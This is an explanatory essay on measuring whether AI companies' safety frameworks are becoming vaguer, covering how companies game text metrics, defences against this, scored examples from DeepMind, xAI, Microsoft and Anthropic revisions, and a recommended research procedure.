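A score can pass every validity test and still stop working once companies know that it matters. For example, frameworks with clear promises are likely to contain more deadlines, because a company that has decided when to do something can easily write the date down, so a count of deadlines is a fair clue to clarity. But if a regulator or a public ranking rewards high counts, companies can add dates to sentences that promise nothing, and the count becomes less informative. This is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

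### Annual reports written for programs

The main evidence that companies write this way comes from Cao, Jiang and colleagues' *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (2020). They tracked the internet addresses that downloaded company filings from EDGAR in batches, and took these "machine downloads" as a sign that programs were reading the filings. They also used five features to score how easily a program could process each filing. When a company's expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, its filings scored 0.24 standard deviations higher for machine readability. Other downloads were not meaningfully linked to that score.

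Making a file easier to process does no harm, but companies also changed their wording, which is more worrying. After Loughran and McDonald published their word lists in 2011, many investors' programs used them to judge the tone of reports. Companies that expected many machine downloads began avoiding words on the negative list only after 2011.

They showed no such change for words on the older Harvard list. If managers had only become more cheerful, they would probably have used fewer negative words from both lists, so the difference suggests that they were responding to the new list in particular.

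These companies also began to avoid words on the uncertainty, weak modal and strong modal lists more than before. Since they avoided strong modals too, they were not just trying to sound firmer. A researcher who counts modal verbs in frameworks should expect the same problem if developers start to care about the result.

In a later abstract of *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao and colleagues add a second event, the 2018 release of BERT, a language model that investors could use to judge tone. They report that companies managed their tone more if they needed outside finance, and less if they faced a high risk of lawsuits. Fines under SB 53 might restrain AI developers in a similar way, but they also give developers a reason to write promises that are hard to break.

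### Laws that set a minimum readability score

US states have gone further and written readability formulas into insurance law. In *Readability Requirements* (2025), the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a group of state regulators, lists minimum Flesch Reading Ease scores of 40 for car and home policies in Arizona, 45 in Connecticut and 50 for car insurance in Colorado. A higher score means easier text. Scores of 40 to 50 correspond to 10th- to 13th-grade reading levels, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Takes on Readability of Insurance Policies*.

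Florida requires a score of 45. The statute, published as the Florida Senate's *Readable language in insurance policies* (2023), gives the formula:

Flesch score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

For this calculation, a sentence can end with a full stop, a semicolon or a colon. Suppose two commas divide a 60-word sentence into three equal parts. If the insurer replaces them with semicolons, the average sentence length falls from 60 words to 20 and the score rises by about 41 points, without any change in wording. The insurer can also exclude medical terms, words that the policy defines and language that the law requires from the calculation. The statute allows all this, but that doesn't prove that insurers exploit it. The statute also requires insurers to avoid unnecessarily complicated wording, which they can't do with punctuation alone.

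A document can score well and still have other problems. A commentary in Insurance Journal (2019) criticizes policies for using "reasonable" and "short time" without defining them. *Don't Tell Me to Read My Policy* (Bach, Cude and colleagues, 2025) describes a 91-page California policy that defines "dwelling" on page 16, then deletes and replaces the definition on page 82 without a page reference. Putting the two definitions side by side would not change the policy's Flesch score.

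*Read But Not Understood?* (Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people understood standard home insurance wording. About 2,500 US homeowners were asked whether a typical policy would cover various losses. Some saw the relevant passages from the country's most common policy template, and the others answered from general knowledge. Seeing the text made people less accurate in three of seven scenarios, by 18 to 33 percentage points. It helped in three others and made no significant difference in one. People who saw the text were more confident.

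The researchers suspect that readers stopped reading too early, because the misleading passages began with broad coverage and restricted it later. The experiment shows that people can misunderstand wording from an industry in which most states regulate readability. It does not show that readability laws are useless, because it did not compare high-scoring text with low-scoring text.

The researchers also expected people who read ambiguous wording to recognise that the question had no clear answer, but in at least some scenarios readers did not. When a framework is tested, readers of a vague commitment may likewise answer "kept" or "broken" when they should answer "cannot tell", which is another reason to check whether they agree with one another.

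Rewriting a document for its readers can improve both its score and their understanding, so a better score is not in itself a sign of gaming. The law firm Browne Jacobson found that UK policyholders' comprehension ranged from 32% to 66% when they applied policies to real-life situations. Its redrafting methods improved comprehension and reduced the reading age of one policy by ten years. The firm has a commercial interest in this result because it could sell the methods to insurers, but the result is plausible.

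### The SEC's plain-English rule

The SEC took a less mechanical approach in 1998, when it required companies to write prospectuses in plain English. Its rule encourages short sentences and the active voice, and discourages legal jargon and boilerplate. Loughran and McDonald note that the SEC has also considered using the Fog index to find badly written documents.

*Regulation and financial disclosure* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) found that the plain English rule substantially changed how managers wrote between 1994 and 2009, even in annual reports, where plain English was only recommended. Companies were more likely to improve the style of these reports before selling new shares, when they had most reason to please investors.

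The improvement may not have lasted. McClane (2018), in *Regulating Substance Through Form*, measured plain English in 2,255 prospectuses for companies' first public share sales. Compliance rose, but the effect faded. Some of the SEC's efforts to regulate style had no effect, and some backfired, with compliance getting worse in the section the SEC had targeted. The average prospectus also grew from just under 43,000 words in 2000 to more than 115,000 in 2015.

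However, McClane found that companies that complied less tended to sell their shares further below the market price, which is often a sign that investors are uncertain about a company. Plain drafting may therefore have helped investors, perhaps because it forced companies to think harder about what they were disclosing. The SEC's experience suggests that pressing companies to write plainly can bring benefits, but that somebody has to keep checking what they write.

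### Saying less when machines are reading

Companies can also respond to AI readers by disclosing less. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain one possible reason in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*. In their model, a company can report its value truthfully or stay silent. Human readers sometimes miss a report. An AI reader never does, but it invents a figure when the company is silent, and investors can't tell invented figures from real ones. They therefore discount every figure that might be real:

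price = F × m + (1 − F) × v

Here v is the figure the AI reader gives, F is the probability that a company stays silent, and m is the average value of silent companies. Suppose company values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and all readers use AI. Then only companies worth more than 50 report, so F is 0.5 and m is 25. A company that reports 80 is priced at 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 80, or 52.5. Silent companies are priced at 37.5 on average, although they are worth only 25 on average, because the invented figures make some of them look better than they are.

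To test the prediction, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied the earnings forecasts that managers choose to publish. They compared companies whose analysts had technical training, and so were more likely to use AI, with other companies before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the launch, the first group's forecasting rate fell relative to the other group's, by 19.8% of the average rate. The two groups had not diverged before the launch. Investors processed the forecasts faster afterwards, but share prices did not clearly reflect more information overall.

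The researchers caution that other explanations are possible and that their results come from the early days of such tools. When they asked GPT-3.5 about forecasts from 100 companies, it gave wrong answers 61.5% of the time for those that had published none, and newer models may invent fewer forecasts. The theory also doesn't always predict less disclosure. *Disclosure under noisy information processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that errors by intermediaries can lead every company to disclose if the cost of disclosure is low enough.

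Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, already offers companies advice on writing for AI readers. Its *The New Rules of AI-Readable Disclosures* (2026) recommends numbers, consistent names and specific descriptions of risks. Companies that follow this advice might inform readers better, but they could also raise their specificity scores without informing readers any better.

Silence would also raise many framework scores, because deleting vague commitments increases the share that are precise, although no remaining sentence is clearer.

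### The cheapest way to improve each score

The table shows how a developer could improve its result on each measure while committing to little or nothing more. The examples are invented.

| Measure | Cheapest edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stickiness, if low scores look better | Reorder sentences, or change one word in every eight, depending on the method | "protect the weights" becomes "safeguard the weights" |
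| Boilerplate | Paraphrase common phrases | "We are committed to safety" becomes "Safety is our commitment" |
| Specificity score | Add dates, places and names of laws | "Since January 2026 our London and Brussels offices have followed the EU AI Act with interest." |
| Details per commitment | Give a trivial task a deadline and a named role | "The head of security will reread this policy by 31 March each year." |
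| Weak-modal share | Replace "may" with "will consider" | "We may pause training" becomes "We will consider pausing training" |
| Readability | Use short words and sentences | "We will act. We will do what we think is right." |
| Bloat | Delete explanations, so that a summary saves fewer words | "We encrypt the weights because thieves could copy them" becomes "We encrypt the weights" |
| LLM rating | Redraft until the model gives a better rating | "sufficient time" becomes "the full time that our testing standard requires", with no such standard published |
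| Human precision score | Define a vague word by the company's own decision | "A serious risk is one that the Safety Officer has classified as serious." |

AI developers are unusually well placed to game an LLM rater, since they can generate and score hundreds of drafts and publish the one with the best rating, even if it scored well only by luck. Raters could make this harder by scoring each document several times and using models from several providers.

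A company can also honestly earn a better precision score while promising almost nothing. For example, it could replace "sufficient time" for outside testing with "at least one hour". Anyone who rewards precision therefore also needs to record how much each commitment requires.

### Defences

Using several measures makes gaming harder, because most of these edits improve only one or two of them. The sentence about the London and Brussels offices raises the specificity score but not the number of details per commitment. Writing "will consider" removes a weak modal but raises the obligation score only from 0 to 1. The researcher should publish the measures separately, because a combined score would let a company offset a bad result on one measure with easy gains on another.

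Scoring only commitments stops companies from raising their scores by adding names and dates to the introduction. It also gives them a reason to turn vague commitments into descriptions or recommendations, which would not be scored. Tracing every commitment from the old version to the new one, as Zhu did, would detect this.

Human reviewers can catch edits that fool a program. If a company has made such edits to six of its 60 commitments, reviewers who read 15 at random have an 84% chance of seeing at least one edited commitment. If it has edited only one this way, the chance is 25%, and that one might be the promise to stop training. Random sampling suits large collections of annual reports, but there are so few AI safety frameworks that people can read every commitment that changed.

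The researcher can also withhold some details of the scoring, such as the test cases, so that developers can't easily write for them. Cao and colleagues found that companies changed their wording after the new list came out, which suggests that they would have had more trouble adapting to an unpublished one.

But secret rules are unfair to the companies. A developer that loses a contract or attracts a regulator's attention because of a low score should be able to find out why, correct its text and challenge mistakes. Outsiders also need to know the rules to check that the researcher did not change them after seeing the results. Secrecy can also favour companies with links to the researchers. G42 scored well with researchers from SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework. The score may simply reflect good advice, but readers would find that harder to judge if the criteria were secret.

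Florida's insurance law takes the opposite approach. Insurers know the whole formula, a company officer must certify the score, and the regulator can ask for more information or accept a lower score when the formula gives a misleading result. This is fairer, but it depends on the regulator looking beyond the score.

A reasonable compromise for frameworks is to publish the scoring method in advance but keep the test cases secret until the scores are published. Before scoring, the researcher would publish the definition of vagueness, the coding rules and some practice cases, along with a hash of the file that contains the real cases. Each company would see its results and have a chance to reply before publication. Afterwards, the researcher would release the file so that anyone could check it against the hash, and would write new cases for the next round. The new cases should be about as hard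 as the old ones, and the researcher should also use them to rescore earlier versions of the frameworks. Otherwise, a change in the cases could look like a change in the frameworks.

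## Testing every measure on the same framework passages

One way to compare the measures is to run them all on a few real revisions and see which ones score the revisions correctly. The test set needs passages that became vaguer and controls, which are revisions that should leave a vagueness score unchanged or lower it.

### Seven revisions

| Passage | Old wording | New wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
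| Threshold (Google DeepMind) | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Vaguer |
| Safety case (Google DeepMind) | "safety case will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "safety cases and mitigations may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" | Weaker, with an open condition |
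| Reviewers (Google DeepMind) | "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" three named councils | "appropriate governance function" | Vaguer |
| Honesty limit (xAI) | "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" | "whether each identified systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable" | Vaguer |
| Review interval (Microsoft) | "Every six months, we will have an explicit discussion" | "At least every twelve months, we will have an explicit discussion" | Weaker, equally clear |
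| Weight deletion (Anthropic) | "In the security context, we will delete model weights" | None | Removed |
| Risk acceptance (Google DeepMind) | "acceptable level of risk for further development or deployment, if, for example" | "acceptable level of residual risk for further development or deployment, if" | Clearer |

The first three pairs come from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published seven months apart. A safety case is an argument, open to assessment, that the company has reduced a model's severe risks to an appropriate level. Zhu quotes the xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic passages. MASK tests whether AI models lie.

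Even in these short passages, the threshold became narrower as well as vaguer. The full threshold in version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, but version 3.0 covers only one that "has been used" that way. Google said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" these definitions.

The passages about reviewers match least closely. Version 2.0 named three councils (the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Compliance Council) as examples of bodies that would approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. The "appropriate governance function" in version 3.0 reviews safety cases before release, which version 2.0 had already assigned to an unnamed "appropriate corporate governance body". Version 3.0 doesn't specify who approves the response plans. Stelling and colleagues treat the change as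 a loss of named reviewers, but a strict coder could record the old sentence as removed.

The last pair, from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), is the control, in which the wording became clearer. Version 3.0 gave its conditions for accepting a risk only as examples, so the company could accept a risk on other grounds. Version 3.1 dropped "for example". This makes the passage only slightly clearer, because the conditions still rely on the company's judgement that a risk is "acceptable" or its security "adequate".

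Two other changes in version 3.1 would have made worse controls. The company now promises an assessment "prior to", rather than "for", a new model's first external deployment, but a footnote allows exceptions for low-risk deployments. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the update, highlights a higher security standard called Security Level 2+. The framework lists measures for that level, such as dedicated insider-risk teams, but introduces them with "may include, for example", so the extra detail doesn't commit the company to any of them.

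### The scores

For the DeepMind threshold, the old phrase has seven words and the new one has five. They share four ("substantially", "accelerating", "from" and "rates"), so the cosine similarity is 4/(√7 × √5), or 0.68.

The other scores follow these rules:

- Each extract counts as one sentence, and the reviewers' old wording includes the full names of the councils (23 words in total).
- For specificity, the denominator is all the words, and plain numbers and lengths of time don't count as items.
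- The weak modals are "may", "might" and "could".
- For the Fog index, numbers and abbreviations count as short words.
- The precision score, from 0 to 2, covers only the element that the company changed. This is the actor for the reviewers, the deadline for the review interval, the action for weight deletion and the trigger for the rest.

| Passage | Cosine similarity | Specificity | Weak modals | Fog | Precision |
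|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.68 | 0.14 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 14.2 → 26.0 | 1 → 1 |
| Safety case | 0.31 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 14.4 → 20.6 | 2 → 0 |
| Reviewers | 0.18 | 0.13 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 17.9 → 27.9 | 1 → 0 |
| Honesty limit | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 11.4 → 21.5 | 2 → 0 |
| Review interval | 0.80 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12.5 → 11.7 | 2 → 2 |
| Weight deletion | No score | 0 → none | 0 → none | 8.0 → none | 2 → none |
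| Risk acceptance | 0.89 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 18.1 → 18.9 | 0 → 1 |

The next table treats the first four passages as blurred, including the safety case, although its main change is from "will" to "may".

| Measure | Flags the blurred passages? | Ignores the longer review interval? | Gets the clearer passage right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Finds changes in all four, without a direction | No | No, it has no direction |
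| Specificity | Two of four | Yes | No, it stays the same |
| Weak modals | One of four | Yes | No, it stays the same |
| Fog | Four of four | Almost | No, it rises |
| Precision | Three of four | Yes | Yes |

None of the measures can score the deleted promise, because it has no new wording. Zhu coded its removal as announced because Anthropic's post said the company was giving up firm unilateral commitments in general, although the post didn't mention model weights.

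### Why some measures succeed by luck

The four blurred passages have lower cosine similarity than the two controls with wording in both versions, but a score below 0.7 doesn't show that a passage became vaguer. The opposite edit, which would have made DeepMind's threshold clearer, would also score 0.68. The scores also depend on the choice of extract. The xAI score is zero because the extracts share no words, but both full sentences contain "risk acceptance criteria", so starting the extracts a little earlier would raise it.

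The specificity score detects Google's removal of the threshold only because "2020-2024" counts as a date. If Google had removed just "e.g. 2x", the score would have risen from 0.14 to 0.20, since the phrase would have one date in five words instead of seven. The score also misses xAI's removal of a numerical limit, because "1 out of 2" isn't one of the seven types of item it counts, though a program might flag the passage anyway by mistaking MASK for an organisation.

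The count of weak modals detects the change from "will" to "may" in the safety case only if the researcher scores that sentence alone. In version 2.0, the next sentence says that the safeguards "may be updated as well". In version 3.0, it says that material updates "will be submitted" for review. Each pair of sentences therefore has one "will" and one "may", so a count for the whole passage would show no change.

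Fog rises for all four blurred passages, but it also rises for the passage that became clearer. Its success on the blurred passages depends on the companies' choice of long words for their vague phrases. If Google had written "the right people" instead of "appropriate governance function", the score would have fallen from 17.9 to 1.2. If it had said that safety cases "may be updated if we see fit", the score for that passage would have fallen from 14.4 to 11.7. Both alternatives are at least as vague as the real wording.

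All these scores would change much less if the researcher scored entire frameworks. In a 5,000-word document, removing one date lowers the specificity score by 0.02 items per 100 words, and replacing one short word with a long one raises Fog by about 0.01. Changes elsewhere in the document could easily hide either effect.

These pairs alone aren't enough to compute a boilerplate score. Whether "accelerating from historical rates" is boilerplate depends on how many other developers use it, so the researcher needs every framework in force at the time of each version. The usual method would also miss "appropriate governance function", because it looks for four-word phrases and this one has three words.

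### Where precision coding needs help

The coded precision score is the only measure in the table that is unaffected by the longer review interval and higher for the clearer passage. But it doesn't capture the change to the threshold, because both wordings earn 1 point. The old wording earns only 1 because "e.g." makes 2x an example, so it is unclear whether progress at 1.5 times the earlier rate would count. The new wording earns 1 because a tenfold acceleration would surely count and an unchanged rate would not. A coder who treated 2x as the threshold would give the old wording 2 points and the new wording 1.

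Asking readers about a particular case solves this problem. Suppose AI progress is now exactly twice as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024. Readers given the old wording should say that the model responsible has reached the threshold, but many given the new wording should answer "cannot tell", because Google DeepMind hasn't said which historical period it means or how much acceleration is substantial.

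Cases also help to interpret the safety-case revision. Suppose monitoring reveals a new way to misuse a model, and the company never updates its safety case. This breaks its promise under the old wording but probably not under the new wording, because "may" doesn't require an update. If readers agreed on both answers, that would show the promise became weaker rather than vaguer, even though its precision score fell from 2 to 0 because of "if deemed necessary". Whether a commitment counts as vaguer should depend on the case results, since they test the definition directly. The precision score can help identify the element responsible.

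The old xAI limit was the opposite, clear but lenient, because a model could give dishonest answers 49% of the time and still meet it. The newer criterion might be stricter in practice, but readers can't tell from the quoted wording.

As another check, counting useful details would detect the removal of xAI's numerical threshold and, if coders accept "e.g. 2x" as a number, the change to DeepMind's. It would miss the change to the safety case passage, which had no countable detail in either version.

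### A hand-picked set cannot show a trend

This set illustrates how the measures behave, but we can't use it to estimate how often frameworks become vaguer, because it consists of passages chosen for their known effects. Choosing five blurred passages and two controls would have produced a different share of vaguer passages without any company changing its framework.

Three of the four blurred passages also come from a single revision by Google DeepMind. Zhu traced 33 commitments in the older version, and the others could well show a different pattern. Some wording in that revision became clearer. In version 2.0, the company promised only to review the framework "periodically", while in version 3.0 it added that it would update it "at least once a year". The company also said in version 2.0 that it intended to evaluate the most powerful models "regularly", and version 3.0 describes a risk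 assessment for each new frontier model's first external deployment.

Selecting only those passages could make the same revision look like an improvement. Researchers have to code every commitment, or a random sample of them, to estimate the overall change. Zhu's 75% figure for weakened, removed or relocated commitments can't substitute for this coding, because weakening a commitment is not the same as making it vaguer.

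### The dispute over Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's change from version 2.2 to 3.0 in February 2026 shows why that distinction matters. The earlier policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and turned some stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced regular Risk Reports and the Roadmap of safety goals.

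Critics see this as abandoning a promise. They argue that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding, and that people relied on it when making career decisions. In their view, a company hasn't committed to pausing under certain conditions if it can remove the commitment when those conditions become inconvenient.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defends replacing rigid commitments with ambitious but achievable goals. He argues that Anthropic could not have met some of the old security requirements in time without stopping or severely restricting its work. The prospect of these consequences also gave the company a reason to conclude that its models had not reached the relevant thresholds. Karnofsky credits the old policy with improving Anthropic's defences against misuse, but regrets that it gave such a strong impression of a unilateral promise to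 pause.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gives their personal views on the revision's gains and losses. They value the Risk Reports, which Anthropic promises every three to six months and which also cover some models that it uses only internally. They also welcome its promise to make a significant effort to match competitors' more effective safeguards when the costs are comparable. But they worry that Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that the new reports still rely heavily on self-assessment. Their view became more positive as they studied the revision.

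A vagueness score could help settle how clear Anthropic's old promise was. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Researchers could show some readers the old policy with this footnote and others the policy without it. Both groups would judge whether Anthropic kept its promise in a case where a competitor releases a dangerous model and Anthropic continues without its own required safeguards. If readers with the footnote mostly answer "kept", the promise was conditional but clear, whereas mostly "cannot tell" answers would mean the footnote made it vague.

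A score could also compare individual commitments with their replacements. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training a model with capabilities comparable to those that required its ASL-3 security standard, until it had put that standard in place. Zhu matches this with a promise in version 3.0 to delay development as needed if Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The new promise looks narrower because it applies in fewer situations, and vaguer because it ends when the company's own belief changes, although readers should test that judgement with cases.

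By contrast, the wording of the policy's threshold for automated AI research became more specific. Williams and Freund report that the older policy referred to a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Version 3.0 refers to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year, so it gives both a rate and a period for comparison, which DeepMind's threshold lost. But Anthropic had already used the same figure to explain its older threshold, so a researcher who left out that explanation would overstate the improvement.

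Deletions could also make version 3.0 look clearer overall. Anthropic's older policy referred to a stricter level of protection, ASL-4, which Williams and Freund say it never clearly defined. Removing a promise based on ASL-4 would lower the average vagueness of the policy's commitments, but it would not address critics' objection that Anthropic now promises less.

A vagueness score cannot settle whether a unilateral pause would make the world safer, whether Anthropic would really have paused, or whether the new reports are adequate compensation. Karnofsky could be right about the drawbacks of rigid commitments, and the critics could be right that Anthropic violated the trust of people who relied on its policy, whether readers find version 3.0 vaguer or clearer than the previous version.

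### A recommended procedure

Researchers who want to find out whether frameworks are getting vaguer should take these steps in order:

1. Define vagueness as the difficulty of telling which actions would keep or break a commitment. Decide which developers, versions and dates to include.

2. Collect every version and the companion documents in force at the same time. Check the extracted text, including footnotes and tables, against the originals.

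3. Match each commitment with its successor. List additions, deletions and relocations separately, and attach threshold definitions to the commitments that depend on them.

4. Compare the definitions, then set aside commitments whose wording and defined terms have not changed. Use similarity scores here to find edits, but not to judge them.

5. Try the coding rules on a small test set with controls, reading each pair in both directions. Revise the rules if they fail, then publish the final version before coding the rest. Report the main results with and without the test passages, because those passages influenced the rules.

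6. Have two people code the changed commitments independently, without knowing the company or which version is newer. They should score obligation and each element of precision, and record separately whether the new version requires less or covers fewer models.

7. Give other readers at least three cases for each changed commitment, including a borderline one. Each reader should see only one version. Researchers can also put the cases to several language models, but should report those answers separately.

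8. Classify a commitment as vaguer if readers find the same cases harder to decide under the new wording, and clearer if they find them easier. Where the readers' answers conflict with the precision scores, publish both and report a range for the final result.

9. For each company, subtract the share of matched commitments that became clearer from the share that became vaguer. Include the unchanged commitments in the denominator. Then test whether the companies lean in the same direction, and repeat the calculation without each company in turn.

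10. Give the companies a chance to correct mistakes. Publish the old and new passages, the scores and the disagreements, so that other people can check the result.

Someone with only a day to examine one revision can follow steps 2 to 4 and read every commitment that changed. For each one, they can write down an action that would clearly have broken the old version and ask whether it would also break the new one. The answers will show which commitments deserve closer examination, but they won't establish an industry trend.
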